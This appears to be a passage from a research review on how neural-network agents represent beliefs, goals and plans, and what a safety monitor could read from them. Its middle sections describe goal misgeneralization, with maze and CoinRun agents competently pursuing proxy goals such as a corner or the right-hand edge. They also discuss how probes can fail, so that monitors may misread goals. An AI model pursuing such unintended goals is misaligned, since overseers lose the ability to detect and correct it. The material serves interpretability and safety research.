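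Hennig and colleagues could better distinguish trained from untrained networks by following their activity over time. An ideal observer stops expecting the liquid after 2.8 seconds, and the networks trained with missing rewards mostly returned to their resting pattern soon after that. Every trained 50-unit network also retained the effect of an odour for longer than that of a reward, as the exact belief does. The untrained networks did not show this pattern.

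Networks with only two units predicted reward about as well as an ideal observer, but a readout recovered much less of the belief from them than from larger networks. Good performance therefore does not guarantee that a readout can recover a full belief.

Networks trained on a different objective can encode different facts. In *Neural Predictive Belief Representations*, Guo, Azar and colleagues (2018) trained networks to predict future observations, without any reward. In one test, an agent moved at random around a square room and could see only the cells near it. At first, the belief decoded from the network was spread over many positions, excluding only those that the agent's past movements made impossible. When a wall came into view at step 32, the belief narrowed to three neighbouring positions, and about 20 steps later it narrowed to one. The decoded belief thus included uncertainty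 as well as a best guess. In three-dimensional environments, the networks captured an object's position better when the object had more effect on what the agent would see later.

### Beliefs in transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have no recurrent hidden state. At each position in a sequence, they use information from earlier positions, and each layer adds its output to a vector of activations called the residual stream, where researchers look for beliefs.

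Poker is a natural test because each player's cards are hidden from the others. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a model with the GPT-2 architecture on more than two million computer-generated hands of six-player Texas Hold'em. A linear probe identified the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair or three of a kind, about 80 per cent of the time. A two-layer probe, which can also detect nonlinear patterns, was correct about 98 per cent of the time. But the rank follows from the player's own cards and those on the table, so identifying it involves no uncertainty about opponents' cards.

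The chance of winning does involve such uncertainty. The simulated players based their bets partly on estimates of it, so estimating it would help a model predict their moves. The two-layer probe's output correlated at 0.59 with estimates from simulated games, explaining about a third of the variance. The probe did best in the earliest layers, which are close to the input. Because it is itself a small neural network, it may be computing some of the answer from the visible cards. Kamel and colleagues did not edit the activations, so it remains unknown whether the model uses the information they decoded.

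Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six openly available language models strings of letters produced by 40 hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is a random process that moves between unobserved states and emits a symbol at each move, so anyone who knows its rules can calculate the exact belief over its states. The language models had to infer the rules from a 20,000-letter string. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.83 to 0.99 at the best layer, while probes trained on shuffled beliefs recovered almost nothing.

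Balcells and colleagues also replaced the belief in the activations at the last ten positions with a different one. In the final third of the layers, this moved the models' predictions to what the new belief implied. Writing in a random belief did not have this effect. This shows that the edited part of the activations affects the output, but that part may not be the belief itself. A belief about the hidden state determines the next-letter probabilities, so editing the belief also edits those probabilities. In one of the four families of process, no linear probe can distinguish the two. In two other families, the activations contained more information about the belief than the next-letter probabilities could account for. It is not yet known whether the models use this extra information for later predictions.

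### Beliefs about other agents

A robot in a hospital corridor has to keep track of porters, patients and other robots, who all react to one another. It could hold a single joint belief about every combination of their states, or a separate belief about each person and robot. Separate beliefs would be much easier for a monitor to read and correct.

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, prove that an observer who sees every action of two interacting agents can keep separate beliefs about their hidden internal states without losing information, provided those beliefs are independent at the start. Each agent's state changes in response to the other's actions, but the beliefs remain independent because each agent's next state depends only on its own previous state and on actions the observer has seen. The observer can therefore update each belief on its own.

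A joint belief about several agents takes more numbers to represent than a separate belief about each, and the difference grows quickly with the number of agents. In one simulation by Ehrlich and colleagues, each agent has three internal states and three possible actions, and passes messages to the next agent in a ring. A joint belief about N such agents takes 9ᴺ − 1 numbers, while separate beliefs take 8N, so three agents require 728 numbers jointly or 24 separately. When they trained transformers to predict the agents' actions, the number of dimensions the activations occupied closely matched the number needed for separate beliefs.

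They then tested whether they could edit the transformer's belief about one of two agents without changing its belief about the other. Linear probes recovered both beliefs with an R² of at least 0.992. They inserted a belief from a different sequence into the part of the activations that held the belief about one agent. They then compared the transformer's forecast with the exact forecast given the new belief about that agent and the old belief about the other. The edit closed about 98 per cent of the gap between the unedited forecast and this target. The forecast covered both agents, so a large disturbance to the other belief would have shown up as an error.

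The edit is better evidence than the probe score. When Ehrlich and colleagues swapped the roles of the two agents, probes reached an R² of at least 0.83 before the transformer was trained. The sequences were only eight steps long, so a probe could easily reconstruct a belief from the inputs. However, editing worked poorly for some of the processes they tried.

Separate beliefs can also be inadequate when some actions are hidden. Suppose the delivery robot sees a porter stop but cannot hear whether a nurse called out. The porter may have stopped because the trolley was stuck or because the nurse called, so anything the robot later learns about the nurse should change its belief about the porter. In one simulation of this kind, hiding either agent's actions increased the exact belief from 8 dimensions to about 22, and the transformers' activations also spread over more dimensions. A monitor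 designed to read two separate beliefs would misread such a network.

These transformers predict what others do and do not pursue goals of their own. The experiment therefore shows that two beliefs can be separable, but it does not show whether a belief can be separated from a goal.

### Beliefs about how the world works

Updating beliefs about the present state of the world with Bayes' rule requires T, the probabilities of what each action leads to. An estimate of T is a world model. Model-free training does not explicitly teach an agent a world model, but Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that a sufficiently capable agent has one, in the sense that anyone who can query its policy can approximate T.

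The environment in the theorem has finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe. The probabilities never change, at least two actions are available, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent receives goals as instructions, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", and a goal may offer a choice between several sequences of this kind. The depth n of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. The theorem makes no assumption about how the agent was built or trained. For any n greater than 1, the estimate P̂ of a true transition probability P satisfies

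|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In the proof, an experimenter offers the agent bets. Suppose an automatic door opens on 70 per cent of button presses, and the experimenter wants to find this number without touching the door. The experimenter tells the agent to press the button ten times, returning to it after each press, and to achieve one of two results: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. The two options require different first moves, so the agent's first move shows which one it is attempting.

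The experimenter repeats the question for each r from 0 upwards. At r = 6, "more than 6" has a 65 per cent chance, so a perfect agent attempts that. At r = 7, "at most 7" has a 62 per cent chance, so the agent switches to that. The agent switches at the median number of openings, 7 out of 10, so the estimate is 0.7. With only ten presses, any true probability between about 0.65 and 0.74 would make the agent switch at the same point. More presses narrow this range but make the goal deeper. An imperfect agent may switch slightly early or late, which the bound allows for.

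A few values show how the bound behaves:

| True probability P | Failure rate δ | Goal depth n | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.07 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 101 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 10,001 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.005 |

Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one must have an accurate world model if it maintains that rate on very deep goals. In the last row, however, the error of 0.005 is about five times the probability itself, so the agent could treat a one-in-a-thousand event as impossible and still meet the standard. Richens and colleagues note that imperfect agents need not learn such rare transitions, which may include the accidents a safety team most wants the agent to anticipate.

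They also tried the method on an agent in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the average error of the recovered model still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agent learned to handle deeper goals.

However, Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent's goals must all come true directly after its first action, even a perfect policy puts no useful limit on the transition probabilities. Roughly, this is because the agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work. It would press the button rather than push the door whether the two succeed 90 and 80 per cent of the time or 9 and 8 per cent. Such agents may still have world models, but their competence is not evidence of one.

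The theorem is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's result that an agent's goals cannot be inferred from its policy alone, because here the experimenter sets the goals and the agent is assumed to be competent at them. Richens and colleagues describe planning, goal inference and their own method as versions of one problem, which is to find the world model, the goal or the policy from the other two.

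This method recovers how the world really works, as far as the agent's success depends on it. A safety monitor often needs to know what the agent has got wrong instead. The same procedure can recover these errors if we assume that the agent acts almost optimally according to its own world model, but then we are assuming that the world model exists rather than proving it. The method also requires an agent that accepts unusual goals about how often a door opens, so it wouldn't work on a delivery robot that accepts only destinations.

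The original theorem applies to agents that observe everything and never act at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions. The failure rate must now be below one half, because an agent that chooses between the two bets by coin toss always does at least half as well as the best agent, even though its choices reveal nothing. The error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

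This result is weaker than it may sound, because the goals in the proof refer to the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. Since the goals set no time limit, the best policy can act at random after the first move until the required presses have happened. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals refer to observations, and may fail if slowness is penalised. Even where the result holds, it concerns the world model and not the belief state, so an agent could know that the door opens 70 per cent of the time and have no idea whether it is open now.

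### Consequences for a monitor

A monitor can read only the information that the policy retains. Suppose the delivery robot's reward depends only on speed, and patients sometimes sleep on trolleys beside its route. If sleeping patients never affected the reward, training did not push the network to represent them. The findings on irrelevant variables suggest that some trace of them may remain, but a monitor should not depend on it. It is safer to give the monitor its own sensor for such facts or to make the policy represent them. Designers can do the latter by building an explicit belief into the architecture or by adding a training objective. Lambrechts and colleagues suggest an objective that rewards mutual information between the hidden state and the exact belief. They propose it to improve performance, but a safety team could apply it to the facts that a monitor needs.

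When a probe fails to find a fact in a policy, the policy may have discarded the fact or may encode it in a form the probe cannot detect. In the poker model, a linear probe would have missed nearly a fifth of the hand ranks that a nonlinear probe found.

A successful probe can also mislead, because the model may make imperfect use of the information the probe finds. Balcells and colleagues found that for most combinations of process and language model, a readout trained on intermediate activations predicted the next letter better than the model's own output did. Similarly, if the delivery robot accurately believed the corridor was closed but turned in because it made too little use of that belief, the probe readings would look the same as if it had turned in out of habit.

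Correcting a belief is harder than reading it. Hennig and colleagues' readout combined all 50 units, so an edit may have to change a whole pattern of activity without disturbing the patterns that overlap with it. Ehrlich and colleagues could find the right patterns because they had written the simulated agents and could calculate the exact belief at every step. Nobody has a record of exact beliefs in a real hospital, so the engineers would have to fit their probes in simulation or on footage that people have labelled with what was true. Those labels may differ from what an ideal observer in the robot's position would have believed.

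## How learned agents encode goals

Goals are harder to look for than beliefs because researchers cannot calculate an ideal goal to compare with a network's activations. The training reward does not show which goal an agent pursues either, since agents with different goals may earn the same reward.

### The wrong goal from the right reward

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a network to steer a mouse through randomly generated mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner. When the researchers put the cheese in random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the top-right corner.

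Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one training was meant to instil. If the mouse had got lost in the new mazes, that would have been a failure of capability instead. They consider misgeneralization more dangerous because the agent uses its skill to pursue the wrong goal. The reward was correct, since the mouse was rewarded for reaching the cheese. But in training the mouse reached the cheese whenever it reached the corner, so the reward could not favour one goal over the other.

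Langosco and colleagues name two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. Training has to be varied enough to produce general skills, and some proxy has to coincide with the intended goal in training and diverge from it later. Both conditions are common. For example, if a delivery robot trained only in buildings with the pharmacy at the east end, it may have learned to go to the east end rather than to the pharmacy.

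More varied training helps agents learn the intended goal. In the platform game CoinRun, where the coin is normally at the right-hand end of each level, agents learned to run right and often skipped a coin placed elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for agents to find them anywhere. The maze agent needed more variation. When Langosco and colleagues enlarged the region where the cheese could appear, the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

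Designers can vary only the features they think of. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) followed this up with more than 1,000 agents and traced the preference to a single colour channel of the image, which the agents used to detect the object. Retraining with the same procedure could change the preference. Two robots with the same training could therefore have different goals, and nobody would notice until a situation arose in which those goals led to different actions.

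A monitor that relies on an agent's value function could report a goal that the policy does not follow. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the policy had learned to move right, while the value function from the same training had learned a proxy based on location.

### Inside the maze network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) was the first detailed study of goals inside such a network. It examined one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, trained in mazes where the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 region at the top right. In new mazes, this agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

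Mini and colleagues first tested whether they could predict if the mouse would go to the cheese or the corner. In about 5,000 mazes, they found the "decision square", where the paths to the two separate. Always guessing "cheese" was right 71.4 per cent of the time. A simple statistical model was right 82.4 per cent of the time using three distances: from the corner to the cheese in a straight line, and from the decision square to the cheese both in a straight line and in steps. For the same number of steps from the decision square, the mouse was more likely to go to the cheese when it was closer in a straight line. The researchers conclude that the network has several goals and that features of the maze determine which one it pursues.

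About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that roughly corresponds to the maze, for a total of 32,768 numbers. By inspecting the grids, the researchers identified 11 channels with high values where the cheese was.

To test whether the network uses these channels, they patched in values from other mazes. The most likely action at the decision square changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the position of the cheese, but they also carry other information. The 40 per cent figure probably understates their role, since the same move can be right for two different cheese positions.

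The researchers could also redirect the mouse by setting a single activation in one channel to +5.5. The mouse often went to the corresponding place and ignored the real cheese. To measure this, they removed the cheese and calculated the probability of each step on the direct path to a chosen square, averaging over steps and then over squares. The average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving real cheese to the square worked better than either, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese. The edits worked less well the further the chosen square was from the route to the top-right corner.

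### A goal or a belief about the cheese

Editing the 11 channels has the effect one would expect from changing a belief about where the cheese is, although Mini and colleagues describe the channels as goal representations. If a technician moves the pharmacy on a delivery robot's map, the robot drives to the new place, but its destination is still the pharmacy. In the same way, a mouse that seeks cheese will go wherever its network represents the cheese as being.

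Of the four tests for separate states, the channels at least partly pass the test of use, because changing them changes the behaviour as predicted. They also kept tracking the cheese in parts of the maze where it never appeared during training, which is some evidence that the reading holds in new conditions. They do less well on decoding, because anyone could read the cheese's position directly from the image.

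The most important test here, which these experiments did not include, is whether the goal can be edited independently. To show that the goal is separate, a researcher would have to change whether the mouse goes to the cheese without changing where the network represents the cheese. One result suggests that whatever controls this choice lies outside the 11 channels. When Mini and colleagues patched in a cheese position far from the corner, the mouse tended to ignore it, just as it ignores real cheese there. The channels seem to supply a location, while some other part of the network determines whether the mouse pursues it. A monitor reading only these channels would report the cheese's position correctly even when the mouse was running to the corner instead.

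*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, studies an agent trained to collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order before reaching a gem. The same channels were active for every target, but at different levels. In a maze without locks, where the agent could collect the keys in any order, it went to the blue key first 93 per cent of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer, without moving any keys, sent it to the green key first 94 per cent of the time.

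This may be another edit to a belief, although it looks like an edit to the goal. The channels are strongly negative in places where the agent still has to go, and they rise towards zero as it collects the keys. According to the thesis summary, adding a constant therefore imitates a later stage of the game. The agent may be going to the green key because its network now represents the blue one as collected. The researcher also set the activations in three arms of the maze to zero, which is within their normal range, and the agent then always went to the fourth arm. When the researcher shuffled the keys, the agent avoided the edited places whichever key was there. This edit changes which places the network represents as worth visiting, and that representation combines where things are with what the agent is after.

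### Replacing the target of a search

If a network kept its goal in one place, a developer could in principle overwrite it. John Wentworth proposes this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), under the slogan "Just Retarget the Search". The developer would find the network's internal concept for what the developer wants it to pursue, such as the user's intentions, and the process by which the network searches for ways to reach a goal. The developer would then make that concept the target of the search.

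The proposal assumes that the network has such a concept in a form that people can identify, and that it contains a general-purpose search, which can find ways to reach whatever target it is given. A satellite navigation system has such a search, since it uses the same procedure to find a route to any address. If both assumptions hold, developers can set the network's goal directly instead of hoping that training instils the right one. They still have to choose the right goal, and Wentworth does not think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

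The second assumption drew most of the criticism. In the discussion below *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, one commenter argues that search takes a lot of computation, so training will favour shortcuts that suit one particular goal. Another says that a chess program's search could in principle aim at keeping as many pawns as possible, but its rules for judging positions and its tables of solved endgames are designed for winning and would be of little use. Wentworth replies that some shortcuts depend on the environment and work for any goal. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, which is a useful guide between any two points. He also notes that people take on new tasks all the time, which suggests that their search can be redirected.

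How far this applies to a given network has to be tested. In the maze network, the edits worked best for squares near the route to the corner. We would not expect this from a search that accepts any target equally well. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* tried to change an agent's goals in a more complex game and found goal-specific reflexes but no search to redirect. Both networks were small, and Wentworth's argument concerns far more capable systems.

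### Scoring goal pursuit from behaviour

Another approach measures how well a proposed goal predicts an agent's behavior, without examining the network's internals. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces one such measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), based on Dennett's idea that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does.

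The measure needs a model of how an agent with the goal would behave at different levels of skill. For each average payoff that an agent could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it, so as to assume nothing beyond the goal and the skill. For a single decision, these policies have the form

π_β(a | s) = exp(β E[U | a, s]) / Σₐ′ exp(β E[U | a′, s])

where U is the payoff, or utility, that expresses the proposed goal. The number β sets the skill. At β = 0 the actions are random, and as β grows the best action becomes nearly certain. The score of the observed policy π is

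MEG(π) = max_β E_π[log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n)]

where n is the number of available actions. It measures how much better the best of these models predicts the agent's actions than random guessing does. With several decisions, the terms add up.

In the paper's example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese, and moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best-fitting model has β = log 2 ≈ 0.69. With this β, exp(β) = 2 and exp(−β) = 0.5, so the model predicts a move towards the cheese with probability 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8. The average log-probability it gives to the mouse's moves is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 ≈ −0.50. Random guessing averages log 0.5 ≈ −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

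A mouse that always moves away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because a negative β predicts its moves perfectly. This is another form of the negated pair in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. MacDermott and colleagues note that putting a minus sign on the scores of policies that do worse than chance would fix this.

The measure also extends to cases where the goal is unknown, by taking the best score over a class of utility functions. The result depends heavily on which class is chosen. If the class includes a utility function that rewards the agent for doing whatever it does, any policy that never acts at random gets the maximum score.

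False beliefs also distort the score. Suppose a mouse always seeks the cheese but is wrong half the time about where the cheese is. It moves towards the cheese with probability 0.5 and scores 0, the same as a mouse that moves at random. As with policy graphs, acting out of habit does not lower the score.

### An argument that goals cannot be measured

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure, behavioural or internal, captures an objective property of the agent. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or anything that relieves hunger, and the more finely one describes goals, the more of them fit the same behaviour. Examining the agent's internals does not obviously help, because different networks may implement the same goal differently. A goal may also depend partly on the world outside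 the agent. For example, a mouse might find cheese by searching for something yellow, without any internal representation of cheese itself.

Rajcic and Søgaard support the argument with an experiment in which they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks with artificial data. They then trained linear and nonlinear probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, and tested the probes on held-out networks. Once there were enough networks for a reliable result, both kinds of probe did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded in networks.

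The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the probes read weights rather than activations and had to generalise from one network to another. The order of hidden units is arbitrary in most networks, so the weight at a given position can have different roles in different networks. A monitor's probe reads the activations of a single network, where each position keeps its role between runs. The weights probably did contain the information, since running each network on examples from both tasks would presumably show which task it had learned. The networks were also classifiers, so they did not pursue anything over time.

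The result does give a reason to expect that a probe fitted to one robot's network will fail on another's, even if both robots do the same job. The objection about fine distinctions also still applies, because a probe labelled "pharmacy" may be detecting "the room with the green cross". Langosco and colleagues' yellow line example shows that an agent can settle on such a feature without anyone noticing. But a monitor only has to distinguish goals that would lead to different outcomes in the building where the robot works, and engineers can test for those by moving the green cross.

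### Goals and beliefs in a language-model agent

An agent can score low on goal pursuit because it has a false belief, so it helps to judge its moves against what it believes about the world. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, did this with GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available language model. At each step the model received a complete text map of a grid, wrote out its reasoning, and chose a move towards a goal square. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15.

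The researchers trained probes on activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model began to reason. Given the activations and a cell's coordinates, a probe predicted whether the cell held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. A two-layer probe was right for up to 75.7 per cent of cells, compared with 39.1 per cent for a linear probe in the same setting. The decoded maps placed the agent and the goal within about two cells of their true positions on average, but often got walls wrong. Because the full map was in the prompt, the probes showed how much of it was available in the activations when reasoning began, not anything the model had inferred.

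The accuracy of the maps decoded by the probes fell from 75 per cent before reasoning to 60 per cent after it. A separate decoder, trained to predict the agent's next ten moves together, got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time before reasoning and 66.5 per cent after. For sequences of five or more moves, the activations from before reasoning gave better predictions, although the decoder got all of the first five moves right only 7.3 per cent of the time. Guessing each move at random would succeed about 0.1 per cent of the time, but this is a weak baseline because a path through a grid often continues in the same direction. A monitor for such an agent would do better to decode the map before the model reasons and the next move afterwards.

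Arghal and colleagues then checked the moves that were wrong on the true grid against the decoded map. On average, 57.9 per cent of them were optimal on that map. In these cases, the agent may have been pursuing its goal competently but with mistaken beliefs about the grid, and a monitor that watched only its behaviour might have wrongly concluded that it was not pursuing the goal.

The figure is probably too high. In an open grid, two of the four moves are often optimal, so a wrong map will sometimes justify a wrong move by coincidence. The decoded maps were also an imperfect guide to what the model represented. Depending on grid size, 61 to 87 per cent of the moves that looked wrong on the decoded map were right on the true one. In those cases the model seems to have had better information than the probe recovered.

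There is also little evidence that the model uses the information the probes decode. When the researchers patched a single layer, replacing its activations with those from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else, the chosen move never changed in 456 attempts. Patching all layers at once always changed it. But patching every layer at the positions that hold the map is nearly the same as replacing the map itself, so it reveals little about where the model stores its beliefs.

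The agent's behaviour revealed one influence that was not part of its task. When a grid contained a key but no door, the agent still collected the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from games that keys lead to progress.

In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) provide stronger causal evidence from a language model that writes code. Their prompts listed two to four tasks for a program, such as checking whether a list contains a palindrome. They found that 122 of the model's attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier positions, carried its current sub-goal. From the output of these heads at a single position, the same model could describe the next operation in words. Descriptions taken at the end of the previous line matched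 the code it then wrote about 60 per cent of the time, and those taken three tokens (words or parts of words) before the operation began matched over 90 per cent of the time. Another language model judged the matches and gave credit for partial ones.

The researchers also moved the encoding from a Python program to a C++ program, and the model then usually carried out the transplanted operation in correct C++. This comes close to independent editing, because the sub-goal changed while the model's representation of the language it was writing in did not. For the other half of the test, they would have to edit the model's representation of the language and leave the sub-goal unchanged.

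The 122 heads can convey the sub-goal on their own, but other heads can convey it too. The model still did well when these were the only heads in the later layers with access to the description of the next task. It also did well when the researchers cut off just these heads, and did not fail often until they cut off 250. A monitor could therefore read the sub-goal from the 122 heads, but disabling them would not stop the model from pursuing it. Sen Sharma and colleagues explain that a transformer cannot carry a state forward indefinitely, so the model keeps rereading its goal from the prompt and comparing it with what it has written so far. In such an agent, correcting the text of the instructions may be more reliable than editing activations.

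### Predicting goals from training history

Someone has to think of a wrong goal before they can build a probe for it. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) try to predict from an agent's training which goals it will have in new situations. They trained agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained most of them again with a different object. They tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects and recorded which object in each pair it reached first.

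Brown and Young tested how these agents chose between two rewarded objects, which training had never required them to do. They gave each object a score for each agent, similar to a chess rating, and used the scores to predict choices they had held back. The predictions were right for 89.7 per cent of pairs, which suggests that the agents' choices were fairly consistent. The agents' preferences depended more on shape than on colour, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues found with their yellow line. Goals from the first stage also persisted after the second.

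To explain such patterns, Brown and Young simulate how training changes a few numbers, one for each colour and shape. An object's value is the sum of the numbers for its features. Each stage of training raises the value of its goal object to a fixed level, and divides the increase among that object's features. In a simplified version where all features are equally easy to learn, the numbers w change to

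w′ = w + ((v* − φ·w) / ‖φ‖²) φ

where φ marks the features of the goal object, φ·w is its present value and v* is the level that training aims for.

Suppose v* is 2 and every feature starts with a value of 0. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a value of 1 each. A second stage on a black cross starts from a total of 1, because "cross" is already worth 1, so it adds only 0.5 each to "cross" and "black". The red cross is now worth 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 and the black cross 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. When the agent reaches one of the two, the model predicts that it will be the red cross 62 per cent of the time, even though the agent trained most recently on black crosses. If it had trained only on black crosses, "black" would be worth 1 instead of 0.5.

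In the full model, some features can be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another. With 57 parameters fitted across 298 agents, it predicted preferences better than the alternatives Brown and Young tried. It also worked on agents trained in two stages when fitted only to agents trained in one. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so the effect of order in the example is real but usually small.

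Brown and Young used one type of network in one type of maze and trained each agent only once, so their results do not show how much preferences would vary if they repeated the same training. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* found that preferences do vary in this way. Engineers can still use an agent's training history to help decide which wrong goals to look for. If a hospital robot learned to deliver to a storeroom before it learned to deliver to the pharmacy, its engineers can build and test a probe for "storeroom" before the robot first goes there by mistake.

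## How game-playing networks encode plans

If a delivery robot's network plans a route, a monitor could read the route before the robot follows it. The route's destination depends mainly on the robot's goal, while its path depends on how the robot represents the building. If the robot is supposed to go to the pharmacy, a route to the storeroom suggests a wrong goal, while a route to the pharmacy through a closed corridor suggests a false belief about the building. If the network holds no route, the robot may be turning out of habit. The monitor could also block a dangerous route without first finding out what went wrong.

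A plan is a sequence of possible future actions that a network represents internally and that influences the action it takes now. Some of the clearest examples come from networks that play Sokoban and chess without built-in search.

### Sokoban and the DRC network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a warehouse to get every box onto a target. Bush and colleagues use boards of 8 × 8 squares with walls, four boxes and four targets. The player moves one square at a time and pushes a box by walking into it. The player cannot pull a box or push two at once, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

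The nine squares below are part of a larger board. A box starts at A1 and has to reach the target at C3. The arrows show one possible route for the box.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | ↓ (box) | | |
| **2** | ↓ | | |
| **3** | → | → | target |

The player starts above A1 and walks down twice, which pushes the box to A3. It then has to step left and down to get behind the box before pushing it right twice.

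The network in these experiments is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, a recurrent design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Training is model-free, with a reward for each box on a target, a larger one for finishing the level and a small penalty for every step. To choose a move, the network goes through four stages:

1. An encoder converts the board into a grid with 32 numbers for each square.
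2. Three recurrent layers process the grid in turn. Each has a memory of the same shape, with 32 numbers per square. It updates each square mainly from that square and its immediate neighbours, along with a rough summary of the whole board.
3. The network runs through the three layers twice more, feeding the top layer's output back to the bottom one. Each pass is called a tick, and three ticks give nine layers of computation per move.
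4. An output stage turns the result into a score for each action and an estimate of future reward.

The memory carries over to the next move, so the network can keep working on a plan while the player walks. After 250 million steps of training, the network that Bush and colleagues studied solved 97.3 per cent of new levels.

### Reading a route from the squares

Bush and colleagues guessed that the network would store its plan square by square. They trained one set of probes to predict the direction the agent will move when it next steps onto a square, and another to predict the direction it will next push a box off the square. Both sets can also predict "never". In the example above, the box label is "down" for A1 and A2, "right" for A3 and B3, and "never" for the rest.

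Each probe reads only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for one square. Most squares are labeled "never", so a probe that always predicted "never" would have high accuracy. The researchers therefore use the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and is high only if a probe finds most of the squares with a given label and rarely applies the label wrongly. For box pushes, probes on the second layer scored 0.91 to 0.93 in all four directions. Baseline probes given only the raw contents of the square scored 0 in three directions and 0.31 in the fourth.

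That baseline is easy to beat, because the contents of one square are little help in predicting where a box will go. When both kinds of probe were given the surrounding 3 × 3 squares, the baseline rose to about 0.4 and the network's score only to 0.93 or 0.94. The network therefore seems to store each part of the plan at the square it concerns. The original probes have just 160 weights and cannot work out a route, so the network must have computed most of it.

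Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores a list of actions in order. They trained probes to predict the action 1 to 10 steps ahead, giving them a layer's whole memory and 64 times as many weights. These probes did only slightly better than the baseline.

The example helps to explain why. Every entry in a list of actions moves up one place after each step, so the network would have to keep rewriting it, whereas the arrow on B3 can stay the same until the box leaves B3. To find the fifth action from the arrows, a probe would have to follow the route from the player's position, including the walk around the box, which a linear probe cannot do. When there are several boxes, there are also several routes, and the arrows do not show which one the agent will follow first.

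Someone who had tried only the list of actions could have concluded that the network had no plan. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) provide evidence of how much the choice of probing target matters. They gave groups of AI agents the trained Sokoban network and the research question, but not the results. The groups recovered 75.8 per cent of the original findings on average, although they missed that the network plans from both ends of a route. Other automated research systems recovered only 6 to 19 per cent. Their records suggest that choosing unsuitable probing targets early on held them back.

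### Improving a plan and changing it

DRC agents solve more levels if they have to stand still for a few steps before moving. Bush and colleagues made their agent wait for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra ticks, and found that the decoded plans became more accurate predictions of what the agent later did.

One test of whether the extra time goes into search used levels with a corridor. One box stands next to a target at the entrance, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the near box straight onto its target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. The agent solved at least half of the levels without waiting when the corridor was 2 squares long, but needed three steps of waiting to do so when it was 14 squares long. In the decoded plans, the agent's path grew backwards from the far end, and the network dropped the push that would block the corridor once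 the path reached the entrance.

The network also changed its plan when the researchers added a wall across the route. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, it sometimes kept the longer one. A delivery robot might keep taking a detour after a corridor reopens, even if its network has registered the change. Its route would then be poor evidence of its current beliefs.

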